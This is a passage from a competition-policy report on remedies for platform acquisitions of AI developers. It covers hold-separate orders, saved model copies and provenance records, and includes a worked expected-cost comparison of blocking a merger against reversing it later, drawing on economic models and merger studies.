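| Hold-separate orders | UK, EU and US | Specific terms on weights, data and outputs |
| Duty to report deals | Large deals in the US and EU | Lower thresholds; reporting of hiring and licensing deals |
| Calling in small deals | UK, Italy and some other countries | A French power; narrower UK tests |
| Saved copies | General duties to preserve assets under UK orders | A full copy with a custodian before closing |
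| Records of origin | EU AI Act documentation on where training data came from | A record linking each model to the data and models behind it |
| Staff return | Terms in individual divestiture orders | Terms agreed before closing |

A saved copy would lose value as newer models appeared, and it would not remove what the platform had gained. Records could be incomplete or false. Keeping both would still cost little compared with a training run, and a company that kept neither would find it harder to argue later that separation was impossible.

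### Acting before or after a merger

Kwoka and Valletti's 2025 paper includes an economic model of when an authority should act on a merger. Acting beforehand is cheaper and easier, but the authority has to predict the merger's effects and may be wrong. If it waits, it can use evidence of what happened, but the remedy costs more and may fail. They conclude that waiting makes sense only if a later remedy would be effective and affordable. Otherwise, the authority should block more mergers in advance, even though it will sometimes block a harmless one.

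The following illustration uses invented numbers to show the trade-off. Suppose a deal has a 20% chance of causing harm worth 100. If it does, the authority will try to reverse it, at a cost of 10, with a 50% chance of success. The expected cost of waiting is

0.2 × (50 + 10) = 12.

The 50 is the harm that remains on average, because half of all reversals fail. Preventing the problem entirely would therefore be worth up to 12 per deal, including any benefits lost by stopping harmless deals. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

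| Change | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Chance of harm 10% or 40% | 6 or 24 |
| Harm worth 50 or 200 | 7 or 22 |
| Chance of successful reversal 90% or 10% | 4 or 20 |
| Cost of reversal 0 or 30 | 10 or 16 |

A hold-separate order mainly affects the chance of successful reversal. If it raised that chance from 50% to 90%, the cost of waiting would fall from 12 to 4, so the order would be worth up to 8 per deal, averaged over all deals, including the 80% that prove harmless. The order would be worthwhile if holding the two companies apart cost 5, but not if it cost 10. An authority that used orders only for deals with a 40% chance of harm would double their value to 16.

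The calculation leaves out the harm people suffer before the reversal. Suppose the harm of 100 builds up evenly over four years and a reversal takes effect after one. People then suffer 25 of that harm even if the reversal succeeds, and the other 75 if it fails. The expected cost of waiting rises to 0.2 × (25 + 37.5 + 10) = 14.5.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2011), in *Ex ante or ex post competition policy?*, include this early harm as well as the benefits of good mergers. In their basic model, the authority learns the truth after one period and can always reverse a bad merger. It does so if the harm still to come exceeds the cost of reversal. If q is the chance that the merger is good, G its benefit per period, L the harm per period from a bad one, k the cost of reversal and n the number of periods left after the first, then allowing the merger and reviewing it later is worth

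q(n + 1)G − (1 − q)(L + k).

To continue the illustration, suppose a harmless deal brings benefits of 5 a year for four years, and blocking the merger is worth zero. Approving the deal permanently is then worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4, so an authority that could not revisit its decision should block it. Approving the deal and waiting a year to decide whether to reverse it is worth 16 − 7 = 9 if reversal always works, but only 1.5 if it works half the time. If the chance of a successful reversal is below 40%, blocking is better. Kwoka and Valletti's survival rate of at most 56% for divested assets is not far above that threshold, and the chance is probably lower for an AI developer that a platform has thoroughly absorbed.

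Waiting may also reveal less if the merged company delays price rises until the review is over, although Ottaviani and Wickelgren note that customers benefit in the meantime. Under a hold-separate order, the authority cannot observe what the combined company would do because the companies stay apart. The order gives officials time to question people and read documents, but they still have to predict the merger's effects.

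### The costs of delay

Holding companies apart has a drawback even when the deal is harmless. ACT's *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026), a position paper from a technology trade association, argues that speed is unusually important in AI and that slow reviews hurt small businesses most. A model that was competitive when the deal closed could be obsolete after a year in which its developer could not use the platform's data or engineers to improve it.

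A developer with enough money and computing power can still train its next model while a hold-separate order is in force during the review. The buyer has to fund the developer's earlier plans, and the CMA recognises that technology companies may need to keep doing research to stay competitive. The order does more damage to a developer that sold itself because it could no longer afford to train new models. If a business is in severe financial difficulty, the CMA may let the buyer take more control under close monitoring, which protects the business but makes a later separation harder.

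Staff may leave because they don't know who will employ them next year, and the most valuable ones have the most offers. An order can require retention bonuses but cannot remove this uncertainty. Separation itself may not drive people away, however, since Kim found that acquired staff were less likely to leave, relative to ordinary hires, when the buyer had chosen to keep the start-up separate. The risk of losing staff grows with the length of the wait, and Meta had to keep Giphy separate for about three years.

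Founders and investors worry instead that platforms will stop buying start-ups. Many of them expect to make their money by selling to a larger company, and fewer people will fund start-ups if those sales stop. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show how the threat of later review can discourage even mergers that would benefit the public on average. The authority takes the company away if the merger proves very profitable because it has weakened competition, but lets the buyer keep it if the merger has created little market power, which may be when the buyer regrets the purchase. They find that in some cases the authority would do better to promise never to reopen the deal.

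Muris and Nuechterlein, a former FTC chairman and a competition lawyer, likewise object to enforcers who "lie in wait" until a merger has closed because they hope for an easier case years later. Both arguments are stronger against late challenges than against prompt orders. The buyer faces much less uncertainty if an authority holds the business separate from the first day and decides within months than if it might sue after ten years. Start-ups can also sell to companies other than platforms, but those buyers may offer less, so some investment would probably be lost, though how much is uncertain.

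The most general objection is that most deals do no harm. *A Sufficient Statistics Approach to Merger Evaluation* (Alfano, Carnehl and Stahl, 2026) examined 152 mergers that the European Commission had approved, comparing the merged companies' revenue with an estimate of what it would have been without the merger. In its model, consumers are better off only if the companies' combined revenue rises. The average merger left consumers neither better nor worse off, but about 20% significantly harmed them.

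That result supports both sides. Most of the mergers caused no significant harm, so an authority that kept the companies separate after every deal would mostly be delaying harmless ones. But if mergers bring consumers no gain on average, consumers lose little from the delays. Harm was more common among mergers that the Commission had investigated in depth (six of 15), so regulators can identify some of the riskier deals in advance. The figures may not carry over to AI, partly because the method depends on the assumption that a merger does not change what competitors can offer. That assumption would be false if a platform bought a developer and cut off its rivals' access to the developer's model.

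Authorities can reduce the burden by ending orders early. The CMA will typically lift an order in full if it provisionally concludes that a merger raises no concerns during the first stage of its review. That stage lasts up to 40 working days, so many harmless deals would be delayed by weeks rather than a year.
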